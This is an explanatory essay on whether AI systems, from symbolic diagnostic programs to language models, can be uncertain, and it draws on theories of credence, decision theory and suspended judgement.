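# Can AI systems be uncertain?

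## What it would mean for a machine to be uncertain

Machine uncertainty, a topic in both the philosophy of mind and computer science, concerns whether an artificial system can itself be unsure of something, roughly as a doctor can be unsure of a diagnosis, and what in the system or its behaviour would make this so. Storing a probability is not enough. A hospital spreadsheet could hold the number 0.9 next to the sentence "this patient has flu" because a clerk typed it there, and nobody would call the spreadsheet unsure about the patient. A diagnostic program could store the same number next to the same sentence after taking in the patient's symptoms. An engineer might well call the program 90% confident, and the engineer may be right, but if so, something besides the stored number makes it confident.

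People who use AI systems want them to hold back when the evidence is thin and commit themselves when it isn't. Rosa points out in *Can machines be uncertain?* (2026) that this wish makes sense only if such systems can be uncertain. Rosa also ties uncertainty to intelligence. An animal that can be uncertain about whether a predator is in a cave has a reason to check before acting. An animal that can only believe that the predator is there, or that the cave is empty, will either act on the first belief without checking or walk in and risk its life.

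### Attitudes toward propositions

Philosophers class belief, hope, fear and desire as propositional attitudes, which are states of having some stance toward a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and it is either true or false. "Snow is white" and its German translation express the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition. For example, Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, while someone else may have a different attitude, such as doubt or dread, toward the same proposition.

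A system's attitude to a proposition matters as much as the proposition itself for predicting what the system will do. Chalmers (2025) gives an example from AI safety in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, where he notes that a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has the war as its goal. The 0.9 stored in the diagnostic program could likewise play different roles. It might record how confident the program is that the patient has flu. It might instead be a temporary supposition, used to work out how many beds a ward would need if nine in ten patients had flu. Or it might rank how urgently the patient needs treatment. Only a record of confidence would bear on whether the program is uncertain about the diagnosis.

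A credence is a degree of confidence that a proposition is true. Credences are usually measured from 0 to 1, where 0 is certainty that the proposition is false, 1 is certainty that it is true, and 0.5 means regarding it as equally likely to be true or false. A person with a credence of 0.25 that it will rain today thinks the chance of rain is one in four. Any credence strictly between 0 and 1 involves some uncertainty. Philosophers disagree about what makes a state a credence, and some hold that a person can also be uncertain simply by having an open question in mind, without any number.

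A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, and philosophers call this kind of standing attitude dispositional. An attitude is occurrent when it is active, as when someone is judging that France has won more medals than Australia. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, occurrent attitudes would lie in the activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it handles one input, and dispositional attitudes in the weights, the settings that persist from one input to the next. So a diagnostic program with no patient on file may already have a dispositional uncertainty about patients with a cough and no fever, if it would return a middling number whenever someone entered those details.

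### Leaving consciousness aside

Belief and doubt seem to be mental states, and nobody has settled whether any machine has a mind or is conscious. Two accounts of these states, functionalism and interpretivism, make it possible to investigate uncertainty in machines without settling that question first.

Functionalists hold that what makes something a particular mental state is what it does, not what it is made of. Similarly, a hard drive can be plastic or steel and use magnetic tape or lasers, but it is a hard drive because of how it interacts with a computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple version of the theory, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to cause a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, and wincing or moaning. In humans, some kind of neural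 activity may fill that role. On this theory, a silicon state in an android could fill it too, and the android would then be in pain.

Belief has its own typical causes and effects. Looking at a red shirt in good light tends to cause the belief that the shirt is red. Believing that an action would bring about something one wants tends to cause an intention to act, and sincere speakers tend to assert what they believe. To find out whether the diagnostic program is uncertain, a functionalist would therefore ask whether the patient's symptoms produced the 0.9 and whether other symptoms would have produced another number. The functionalist would also ask whether the 0.9 leads the program to recommend a further test, or to print "probably flu" instead of "flu". The clerk's entry in the spreadsheet has no such connections, which is why it seemed absurd to call the spreadsheet unsure.

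Causes and effects also help to fix what a state is about. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that naturalistic theories of content have converged on two conditions: the state must reliably carry information about some feature of the world, and the system must use that information to guide what it does. A representation must also be capable of error, and causal connections alone do not explain what would count as an error. Many philosophers therefore appeal to the history of evolution or learning that gave the state its function. A functionalist who considers only present causes and effects cannot easily include that history.

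Interpretivists start from a system's behaviour. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) describes a strategy for predicting behaviour called the intentional stance. The predictor treats an object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want given its purpose, and expects it to act accordingly. The strategy works on people almost all the time. It also works on a chess computer, which we can predict will leave a knight alone if taking it would lead to the loss of a rook. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and extensively is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

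Such a system doesn't need to contain anything that looks like a stored belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a chess program that almost always tries to get its queen out early, although no line of its code represents that aim. An interpretivist could likewise call the diagnostic program uncertain even if 0.9 appears nowhere in it. The program would have to ask for more tests when the symptoms are ambiguous, make a diagnosis right away when they are clear, and generally behave in ways that uncertainty would explain.

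The obvious objection is that the strategy works on too many things. Dennett himself mentions an electrician who protected a water pump by reasoning that lightning always wants the best way to ground. Interpretivists reply, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains, that interpretability is enough for belief only where talk of beliefs and desires explains a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would. Lightning presumably fails that test, since physics explains it better. Even so, Chalmers thinks that most philosophers reject the step from interpretable behaviour to belief. In a later paper, quoted at length in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), he uses the word quasi-belief for whatever the interpretivist's test detects. He concedes that even a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment has quasi-beliefs. Congdon objects that the notion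 is of limited use for language models, because a single instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs. This objection has some force against systems whose apparent opinions change with the prompt, but much less against a diagnostic program that treats like cases alike.

In a 2025 paper, Chalmers avoids the dispute over machine minds in a more general way. People usually understand beliefs as mental states, so anyone who denies that machines have minds will deny that they have beliefs. But engineers also speak of a system's models, goals and probabilities without implying that it has a mind. Chalmers therefore defines a wider category, generalized propositional attitudes, for states that help to explain behaviour as beliefs and desires do but do not require a mind. A thermostat has such attitudes when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70 degrees.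 If a critic insists that attitudes require consciousness, free will or understanding, Chalmers can accept this for ordinary beliefs and still use the generalized kind.

Chalmers sees reasons to attribute attitudes to a program even though an engineer could in principle predict everything it does from its algorithm. He argues that a human may be unable to follow such a prediction, and that it would not explain why the system acted as it did. It may also miss generalizations.

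This move replaces the critic's question with one that researchers can investigate, but it does not refute the critic. Chalmers leaves room for a separate inquiry into whether machines have beliefs in the full sense, though he suspects that the dispute is partly verbal because "belief" can mean several things. Other papers take a similar approach. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a technical paper, models an AI system's beliefs mathematically without committing to "mind" or "consciousness". *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of what things are like and treats whether AI systems have them as a largely empirical question. Some philosophers do make experience a condition for belief. According to *AI Wellbeing*, Eric Schwitzgebel holds that a machine without experience could be at most a borderline believer.

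If the wider category of attitudes includes a thermostat's states, finding that a diagnostic program has attitudes too tells us little. It is harder to say what role a state must play to count as uncertainty rather than belief or supposition, and Rosa takes up that question.

### Uncertain information and an uncertain system

People often call a matter uncertain when they mean only that the available evidence leaves it open. Rosa separates this from uncertainty in whoever has the evidence. Evidential uncertainty is the failure of the information a system holds to settle a question. Subjective uncertainty is the system's own state of being uncertain. (Rosa's word for the evidential kind is "epistemic", which machine-learning researchers use in a different sense.)

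A person's uncertainty and uncertainty in the evidence can each occur without the other. Rosa imagines being 100% sure that there are intelligent aliens on some distant planet when the evidence leaves the matter open. Someone else may have conclusive evidence that they can learn Italian and still be unsure whether they can.

The same mismatches can arise in a diagnostic program. Suppose a patient has a cough and a mild fever, which fit flu and a heavy cold equally well, but the program has a rule that marks every patient with both symptoms as a flu case. It files the patient under flu and recommends treatment, and nothing in it reflects that the information leaves the diagnosis open. Now suppose the record also contains a laboratory result that settles the matter, but a second program never reads that field. It keeps 0.6 next to "flu" and goes on requesting tests as if in doubt, although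 the information is conclusive. Anyone who examined only the data would misjudge both programs. When users complain that an AI system jumps to conclusions, they are complaining that it lacks the subjective uncertainty to match the evidential uncertainty.

A program can also behave randomly without being uncertain. Suppose a program ignores a patient's symptoms, simulates the roll of a die, and prints "flu" on any number from one to five and "no flu" on a six. Over many runs it prints "flu" about 83% of the time, so an observer could reasonably have a credence of 0.83 that the next printout will read "flu". But that credence is the observer's, and it is about the printout. Nothing in the program varies with the patient's condition, and the program does nothing that doubt would explain, such as calling for a test. Conversely, a program that always returns 0.9 for the same symptoms has no randomness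 in it but may still be uncertain.

A system whose workings involve chance can still have settled attitudes. Hilary Putnam, an early functionalist, thought the mind was best modeled as a probabilistic automaton. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a machine whose instructions give only the probability that it will enter each next state and produce each output. Such a machine could firmly believe something and still vary in what it does next, because the probabilities in its instructions describe how it moves from state to state, not how confident it is in anything.

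### Symbolic programs, neural networks and language models

How a machine could be uncertain depends on how it stores and processes information. A symbolic program applies explicit rules to explicit formulas. Rosa gives an example modeled on MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s. The program receives formulas such as fever(a) and coughs(a), which mean that patient a has a fever and coughs, and it has a rule that anyone with a certain set of symptoms has flu. It matches the formulas against the rule and writes flu(a). A programmer can open the file and point to the rule. Such a program can also attach numbers to formulas and store the pair ⟨flu(a), 0.9⟩ as another item in its memory.

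A neural network offers no such rule to point to. It consists of simple units in layers, and each connection between units has a number, its weight. A unit multiplies the values that reach it by the weights on their connections, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, whose output goes on to the next layer. The list of values in a layer at one moment is an activation vector. In a toy flu network, three input units could stand for fever, cough and headache, with the value 1 for a symptom that the patient has and 0 for one that the patient lacks. Let the weights to a single output unit be 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. A patient with a fever and a cough but no headache gives the input vector ⟨1, 1, 0⟩ and the sum

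1.5 × 1 + 1.0 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5.

A common choice of output function, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns this sum s into about 0.92. The result looks like a probability, but it would look like one with any weights, because the logistic function maps every sum to a number between 0 and 1. The same toy network gives a patient with no symptoms a score of 0.5, which a doctor would not take as an assessment of the patient.

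During training, an algorithm measures the network's error on the training examples, called the loss, and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce it. After enough examples, the network may diagnose flu as well as the symbolic program does. It then contains the information that patients with these symptoms have flu, but only in its weights taken together. Rosa describes such information as distributed, meaning that no single formula in the network expresses it.

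A language model is a large neural network for text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any sequence of tokens it computes the probability of each possible next one:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

The token "be", for instance, might get the highest probability after "To be or not to". To produce a text, software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. It can pick the most probable token each time, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random according to the computed probabilities. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens those probabilities. Two runs on the same question can therefore produce different answers, and a user can change how often this happens without changing the model's weights. Millière and Buckner cite an argument by Keeling and Street that temperature and sampling settings distort any estimate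 of a model's confidence based on the consistency of repeated answers. The die-rolling program is an extreme case of this problem.

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens. If it gives the token "flu" a probability of 0.9 after the words "The patient has", that number measures how likely the token is to come next. Interpreting it as the model's degree of confidence that the patient has flu requires a further argument.

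Developers first train a chatbot's underlying model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text and code, and then train it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, reserves the term "language model", in its strict sense, for the function from token sequences to probabilities. That function does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot, so Shanahan finds it misleading to speak of its beliefs. Talk of belief becomes more fitting as the surrounding system grows richer. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is to infer from a model's pretraining on token prediction that predicting tokens is all it does. Their caution about what training can build into the function is compatible with Shanahan's about the bare function.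 Rosa classes language models as hybrids of neural and symbolic systems because they can also integrate symbolic rules, whereas Millière and Buckner class them as neural networks. The choice of label matters little as long as it is clear whether a claim about uncertainty concerns the bare model or the whole chatbot.

Even if all of these systems have propositional attitudes, at least of Chalmers's generalized sort, it doesn't follow that they can be uncertain. A symbolic program could store either flu(a) or its negation for every patient and act on what it stored. It would then have something like beliefs, but no state between acceptance and rejection. Rosa has another reason to separate having propositional attitudes from being uncertain. Some uncertainty may be directed at a question rather than a proposition, and a complete list of a system's propositional attitudes could then leave it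 out. The graded confidence that the 0.9 was supposed to record is directed at a proposition, and the difficulty there is explaining what makes a number a degree of confidence.

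## Degrees of confidence: what makes a state a credence

Defining a credence as a degree of confidence doesn't settle what kind of state confidence is. Philosophers have explained it in terms of a person's choices, an inner state behind those choices, the best overall interpretation of the person, or thoughts about probability. The diagnostic program would have to pass a different test under each account to count as having credences.

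Most theorists hold that a rational agent's credences obey the axioms of probability. If Cr(P) stands for the agent's credence in a proposition P, the axioms are:

Cr(P) ≥ 0 for every proposition P;

Cr(P) = 1 if P is bound to be true, as "it will rain or it won't" is;

Cr(P or Q) = Cr(P) + Cr(Q) if P and Q cannot both be true.

It follows that Cr(not P) = 1 − Cr(P). Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.6 that a patient's symptoms come from flu and 0.3 that they come from a heavy cold, and assumes that they cannot come from both. The doctor's credence that they come from one or the other should then be 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for everything else. The axioms only rule out certain combinations of credences, such as 75% confidence in both a proposition and its negation, so they do not determine the doctor's initial 0.6. People sometimes seem to hold such combinations, so whether an agent must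 obey the axioms to have credences at all is a separate question.

### Bets and preferences

In *Truth and Probability* (1926), the philosopher Frank Ramsey described the degree of a belief as, roughly, how far a person will act on it. Bets offer a way to measure this. Suppose Nora will pay at most 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain values the ticket at 0.7 × $1 = 70 cents, so they expect to gain 10 cents on average if they buy it for 60 cents and to lose 10 cents if they buy it for 80. On the simplest betting account, Nora's credence in rain is her highest price divided by the prize, which is 0.7.

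The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti used betting prices to argue for the axioms as well. If Nora would also pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it stays dry, she could spend $1.20 on two tickets that together always pay one dollar. Her prices correspond to credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in dry weather, which ought to add up to 1, and buying both tickets would lose her 20 cents whatever the weather.

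Moving from a price to a credence requires an assumption about utility, the value that an agent places on outcomes. Nora's utility must rise evenly with money, and a dollar must be worth the same to her in any weather. Suppose instead that a dollar is worth twice as much to her on a wet day, when she needs it for the bus. If she pays 70 cents, she gains 30 cents in the rain, which count double, and loses 70 cents if it stays dry. With a credence of p in rain, she breaks even when

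p × 2 × 0.30 = (1 − p) × 0.70,

which gives p ≈ 0.54. Her price of 70 cents therefore fits a credence of 0.7 with one set of values and a credence of 0.54 with another.

A bet can also change the credence it is meant to measure. Nora may be 95% confident that she will make no bets this week, but she would pay nothing for a ticket on that proposition, since buying the ticket would make it false. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, regard such interference as a fundamental problem for identifying credences with betting rates.

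Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derives credences and utilities together from preferences, so that nobody has to assume the utilities beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates his set-up with a walk. The world is in one of two states, rain or no rain, and the walker has no control over which. An act assigns an outcome to each state. Going out without an umbrella leads to a miserable wet stroll if it rains and a very comfortable one if it doesn't, while taking the umbrella leads to a comfortable stroll either way. The expected utility of an act f is the sum, over all states s, of the utility of its outcome in that state times the probability of the state:

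U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) · P(s).

Suppose the miserable stroll has a utility of 0, the comfortable one 6 and the very comfortable one 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 6, and leaving it at home has an expected utility of 10 × (1 − p), where p is the walker's credence in rain. A walker who maximises expected utility takes the umbrella whenever p is above 0.4.

Savage's representation theorem goes in the opposite direction, from preferences to probabilities. If an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one probability function that, together with a utility function, gives one act a higher expected utility than another exactly when the agent prefers the first. The utility function is also unique, apart from its zero point and unit. The axioms require the agent to rank all acts consistently and, when comparing two acts, to ignore any state in which they have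 the same outcome. The agent must also value an outcome equally in every state, which rules out Nora's bus fare. Some of the acts in the ranking are bizarre, such as one that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

If someone would rather bet on heads than on tails for the same prize, that suggests they consider heads more likely. Savage went further and defined "considers more likely" in terms of such preferences.

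### What preferences leave open

Savage proved that a certain description of the agent exists, but that description could still be wrong about the agent's mind. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, draw an analogy to a bank machine, which we can represent as a tireless human teller although it isn't one.

Meacham and Weisberg also imagine Sherlock Holmes maximising expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, yet he prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem still assigns him his old probabilities, which no longer describe what he thinks. A critic could doubt that anyone could be in such a state,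 but Meacham and Weisberg reply that this doubt relies on a further assumption about how credences and preferences are connected, which the theorem does not provide. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise finds nothing in such theorems to show that the constructed probabilities must be the agent's degrees of belief.

Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that the same preferences even fit belief states that break the probability axioms. The formula b = 9p + 1 rescales Nora's probabilities to run from 1 to 10. Her 0.7 for rain becomes 7.3 and her 0.3 for no rain becomes 3.7, which add up to 11. If her rule of choice also changes, so that it weights each utility by (b − 1)/9, she will choose exactly as before. Perhaps b is only p in other units, as Fahrenheit is to Celsius, but then some fact about Nora other than her preferences must make the two descriptions equivalent.

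Other people have credences but too few preferences to reveal them. Eriksson and Hájek (2007) raised the problem of someone who is indifferent among all outcomes. Such a person could presumably still think rain is more likely than snow, but would not care which one a prize depended on.

Most people have plenty of preferences, but these often violate the axioms. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a well-known example with 100 lottery tickets. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many of the same people prefer a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets to one that pays $2,400 on 34. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, their first preference requires

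0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500),

and their second requires the reverse. No utility function satisfies both.

If credences are by definition whatever Savage's theorem yields, people with these preferences have none. Meacham and Weisberg add that this definition would make it pointless to advise anyone to have probabilistic credences, since everyone with credences would already comply. A defender could claim instead that the theorem describes people approximately, but Meacham and Weisberg answer that other psychological theories of choice do so better. By 1929, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey had given up his psychological reading of subjective probability and instead read it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

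The best reply to these objections is more modest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* suggests that when an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, the best explanation is usually that the agent has the beliefs and desires the theorem assigns. This seems right in many ordinary cases, but it makes preferences only evidence of credences, which other evidence can outweigh. For example, someone who knows that Nora needs bus fare on wet days has a reason to put Nora's credence below 0.7, whatever she pays for the ticket.

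### Inner states and overall interpretations

Mentalists hold that credences are real mental states that help to cause people's choices. On one version, credences would appear in a list of the fundamental human attitudes, even if they turned out to be brain states. Meacham and Weisberg prefer a cautious position, on which the idea of a degree of belief grew out of everyday talk about confidence, and only empirical psychology can show how such states behave or whether they exist. They see no reason for that research to give choice a special place, because beliefs are also connected to perception, memory and emotion. For example, many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still rather leave the room than brush one off the desk, and their behaviour alone would suggest that they believe cockroaches are dangerous.

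Mentalists can easily describe Holmes after the blow to his head, or the person who is indifferent to everything, but they find it harder to explain what makes an inner state a credence of 0.7 rather than 0.6, or a credence rather than a supposition. Functionalists can answer by describing the state's causes and effects. A credence in rain rises when the sky darkens and falls when it clears. The higher it is, the more Nora will pay for the ticket and the more willing she is to carry an umbrella. The diagnostic program's 0.9 would count as a credence by the same standard. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, also define credences as mental states. They consider it at least plausible that language models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive.

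David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) gives an interpretivist account. Lewis supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and asks how those facts determine what Karl believes and wants. The right interpretation has to make Karl's behaviour broadly reasonable by the standards of decision theory and assign him opinions that make sense in light of his life and evidence.

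This second requirement helps with Nora, whose 70 cents fitted a credence of 0.7 or 0.54. If she has just read a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, and nothing else suggests that she needs money more on wet days, 0.7 is the better interpretation. An interpretivist would probably deny that Holmes has Moriarty's credences, since neither his conduct nor his history supports them. Anyone who finds the Holmes story coherent will consider that an objection to the theory. If 0.70 and 0.71 make equally good sense of everything Nora has seen and done, an interpretivist should conclude that her credence is not exact to two decimal places.

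### Thoughts about probability

Another proposal is that a credence is an ordinary thought with a probability in its content. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, gives the example of Amy, who is 50% confident that her package has arrived. On this proposal, she believes it is 50% probable that the package has arrived. The 50% is part of what she believes and does not measure how strongly she believes it.

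The proposal needs a suitable kind of probability, and Lennertz chooses evidential probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition. Physical chance is unsuitable because the package has by now either arrived or not, and Amy knows that the chance is 0 or 1. Using her own degree of confidence would make the proposal circular. Evidential probability could also explain why it is irrational to be 75% confident both that the package has arrived and that it hasn't, because the two thoughts would contradict each other. Critics respond that this explanation assumes that the everyday notion of evidential support obeys the probability axioms.

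The main objection, in Jason Konek's version, is that people can be 50% confident without thinking that anything is 50% probable. Suppose Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if the prime number 2⁸²⁵⁸⁹⁹³³ − 1 ends in 1 or 3. She knows that a prime of this size must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and that arithmetic alone determines which. So she knows that her evidence either guarantees that the package has arrived or rules it out. She hasn't done the calculation, so her credence is 50%, but she believes that the evidential probability is either 0 or 100%.

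Lennertz answers that Amy accepts that the probability is 50% without believing it. Accepting a claim here means relying on it for some purpose. A person can accept Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land while believing that Einstein's theory is true. A diner who keeps getting either $45 or $55 when she calculates a complicated tip can settle on $50, although she is sure $50 is wrong. Similarly, Amy can rely on the 50% figure when deciding whether to ask a neighbour to look for the package.

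This explains Amy's behaviour, but it is doubtful that credence could consist in acceptance. People can accept a claim at will, for practical reasons, and in one setting but not another. Amy cannot become more confident that the package has arrived just because planning on it would be convenient. Lennertz leaves open whether acceptances of this kind are credences. If they aren't, Amy has no credence of 0.5 and only acts as if she did, which is hard to believe of someone who has divided her confidence equally among four possible digits.

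The proposal is also demanding. Young children and animals may lack the concept of probability, and if they do, the proposal seems to leave them without credences, though its supporters dispute this. To have credences, a machine would have to represent probabilities as part of what it believes, and a state that only grew stronger or weaker with the evidence would not be enough.

### Credence and plain belief

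People have degrees of confidence, but they also simply believe things. A doctor believes that the patient has flu, writes it down and moves on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes one way to connect belief and confidence, called the Lockean thesis. Under this thesis, an agent should believe a proposition if and only if their credence in it is above a certain threshold.

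The philosopher Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox is a problem for this thesis. Suppose the threshold is 0.99 and a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. A well-informed person has a credence of 0.999 that ticket 1 will lose, and so should believe that it will. The same is true of every other ticket. If people should also believe whatever follows from their beliefs taken together, this person should believe that all 1,000 tickets will lose. But they are certain that one will win. A higher threshold doesn't help, since a threshold of 0.9999 leads to the same result in a lottery with 100,000 tickets. A threshold of 1 would avoid the paradox, but it would leave people with hardly any beliefs.

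Kyburg kept the threshold and gave up the principle that people should believe the conjunction of everything they believe. Other philosophers deny that a high credence is enough for belief. In their view, someone who holds a lottery ticket before the draw doesn't believe that it will lose, only that it almost certainly will.

Kyburg's solution fits a program that diagnoses patients one at a time. Suppose it enters "flu" in a patient's file whenever its credence reaches 0.95, and it does this for 100 unrelated patients, each with a credence of exactly 0.95. The probability that all 100 entries are correct is 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%. Each entry is reasonable, but the program should not infer that all of them are correct. If the entries are beliefs, the program needs to keep its credences as well, because the entries alone don't show how likely an error is.

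### Doubts about human credences

Some philosophers suspect that people have plain beliefs and no credences. Richard Holton, in *Intention as a Model for Belief* (2014), is sceptical that there is anything like credences as theorists usually understand them. He takes beliefs to be stable, all-out states that let creatures with limited minds plan and coordinate. It is hard to see how a person could keep a number for every proposition and update them all whenever new evidence came in. Preferences like those in Allais's lotteries also lend his view some support, although they could equally come from people who have credences but don't maximise expected utility.

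Similar doubts come up about machines. Jessica (2026), in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, recounts how a listener interrupted a talk on medical decisions by language models to object to the word "beliefs". The speaker replied that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent. That is a fair answer to anyone who holds machines to a standard that people fail, but it does not show that the models have beliefs.

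If Holton is right that people lack credences, whether machines could have them depends on why people don't. If human minds are too limited to keep track of so many numbers, a computer might still have credences, at least about a narrow subject such as the diagnosis of flu. If instead the notion of a credence is confused, machines don't have them either. In both cases people would still be uncertain about many things, as Holton can hardly deny, so it would have to be possible to be uncertain without credences. A machine without credences might be uncertain in that way too.

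### When a credence amounts to uncertainty

If people and machines do have credences, two agents can share a credence of 0.5, which seems to leave the most room for doubt, and still respond very differently to the same evidence. Ben is about to toss a coin that he knows to be fair. Carla's coin comes from a trick shop and could be biased to any degree in either direction. Both have a credence of 0.5 in heads, and both would pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if their coin lands heads. Each then sees ten heads in a row. If Ben is still certain that his coin is fair, his credence in heads on the next toss stays at 0.5. If Carla began by treating every degree of bias as equally likely, hers rises to 11/12, or about 0.92.

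The single number 0.5 doesn't capture this difference. Carla's credences about the bias do, but describing her this way implies that she has very definite opinions. She would have to be exactly 10% confident, for instance, that her coin's chance of heads lies between 0.6 and 0.7, when she might well say she has no idea.

Some theorists therefore represent an agent like Carla by a set of probability functions and say that her credence is imprecise. Every function in Ben's set assigns heads a probability of 0.5. The functions in Carla's set might assign it anything from 0.2 to 0.8, which are her lower and upper probabilities. Under a common betting rule, Ben should buy the one-dollar ticket on heads for less than 50 cents and sell it for more. Carla should buy it for less than 20 cents and sell it for more than 80, and between those prices she may refuse to do either.

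In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described choices that seem to call for this treatment. Many people would rather bet on a draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, whether the prize is for red or for black. No single probability function explains their preferences, since it would have to give both red and black a probability below 0.5 in the unknown urn.

Sets of probabilities have their own difficulty in representing an agent who starts out completely ignorant and then learns. The natural way to represent complete ignorance is a set that includes every possible opinion about the coin's bias. Even after ten thousand heads, some function in that set will still give the next head a probability close to 0 and another will give it a probability close to 1, so the agent would never learn anything from the tosses. Leaving the most stubborn opinions out of the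 set avoids this, but then the set no longer represents complete ignorance.

Ben is uncertain too. He is certain of the coin's chance of landing heads, but he doesn't know whether it will land heads. Carla is uncertain about both. So a machine can be uncertain without imprecise credences, but it needs either those or further credences about the chances to represent how little evidence it has.

High credences are harder to classify. Nora has taken the 6:10 train many times. When a friend asks, she answers flatly that it leaves at 6:10, although she would admit that timetables change and would put her credence at 0.99. A credence of 0.99 implies slight uncertainty, but few people would call her uncertain, and neither would she unless something important, such as a job interview, made her look up the time. Suppose she also holds one of the 1,000 lottery tickets and the draw took place an hour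 ago. Her credence that her ticket has lost is 0.999, higher than her credence about the train. Yet she would say that she doesn't know whether she has won, and she checks the result. No threshold for credence could make Nora sure about the train and unsure about the ticket. The two cases seem to differ in whether she treats the question as open.

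## Being uncertain about a question

Some philosophers hold that certain kinds of uncertainty are attitudes to questions. On their view, when Nora is uncertain whether she has won the lottery, her attitude is directed at the question "Have I won?" rather than the proposition that she has won. An interrogative attitude, such as wondering, being curious or being uncertain, is one whose content is a question.

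Much of the debate is about suspended judgement, which means taking a neutral stance on a question, as an agnostic does on whether God exists. Suspended judgement may require more than plain uncertainty does, but most arguments about one also bear on the other.

### Questions and their answers

The answers to a question are true or false, though the question itself is neither. Friedman (2014), in *Question-Directed Attitudes*, sets out a standard treatment on which a question divides up the ways the world could be. For example, the question of whether Alice, Bill, both or neither went to a party has four complete answers: both went, only Alice went, only Bill went, or neither did. Exactly one of these must be true. "Alice went" is only a partial answer, because it leaves open whether Bill did.

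A yes-or-no question has just two complete answers, and anyone who understands the question can state both. But someone can understand a "what", "who" or "why" question without being able to state all its possible answers. We can tell from "What is the earth's core made of?" only that an answer will have the form "the earth's core is made of x". Friedman (2024) points out in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude* that nobody could list everything that might take the place of x, and that most people lack the concepts of many of the substances. Someone without the concept of sulphur cannot consider whether the core is made of sulphur, but can understand the question of what the core is made of and suspend judgement about it.

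English grammar offers some support for the idea that attitudes can be directed at questions. People believe that the bus is late, but they wonder, in the relevant sense, whether it is. Friedman treats this as only suggestive. We can also say that Alice has beliefs about who robbed the bank, even though those beliefs are attitudes to propositions. The argument therefore has to rest on the nature of the attitudes rather than on the grammar we use to describe them.

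### Not considering, not knowing, being uncertain and being curious

Friedman (2013) argues in *Suspended Judgment* that neutrality on a question is more than a lack of belief. The paper's example is whether Charles de Gaulle took a walk along the Seine on July 24, 1967, which hardly anyone has considered before reading the question. If having no belief either way were enough for uncertainty, readers would have been uncertain about de Gaulle's walk for years, and cavemen would have been uncertain about what the Large Hadron Collider would find.

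Never having considered a question is also different from being ignorant of its answer. A reader who knows that de Gaulle was in Montreal that day, giving a famous speech, had the means to answer before anyone asked. Most other readers were ignorant of the answer before they read the question and still are. Machines are ignorant of many things too. Rosa gives the example of a neural network designed to sort animals into mammals and non-mammals. It has no information about where you are at the moment, but that doesn't make it uncertain about it.

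Considering a question doesn't always turn ignorance into uncertainty. Friedman imagines someone who starts to think about a question just before the plumber arrives, and then drops it. He has considered the question and believes neither answer, but he has taken no stance on it. By contrast, a reader who sees that nothing she knows would settle the question, and leaves it open, has taken a neutral stance. Refusing to think about a question isn't a neutral stance either. Someone terrified of spiders may avoid forming any belief about how well they see, just to keep spiders out of mind.

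In everyday speech we might still call the man with the plumber unsure, since he would say "no idea" if someone asked him again. But he would say the same about thousands of questions nobody has asked him, so his answer would be good evidence that he doesn't know but would do little to show that he had been uncertain all along.

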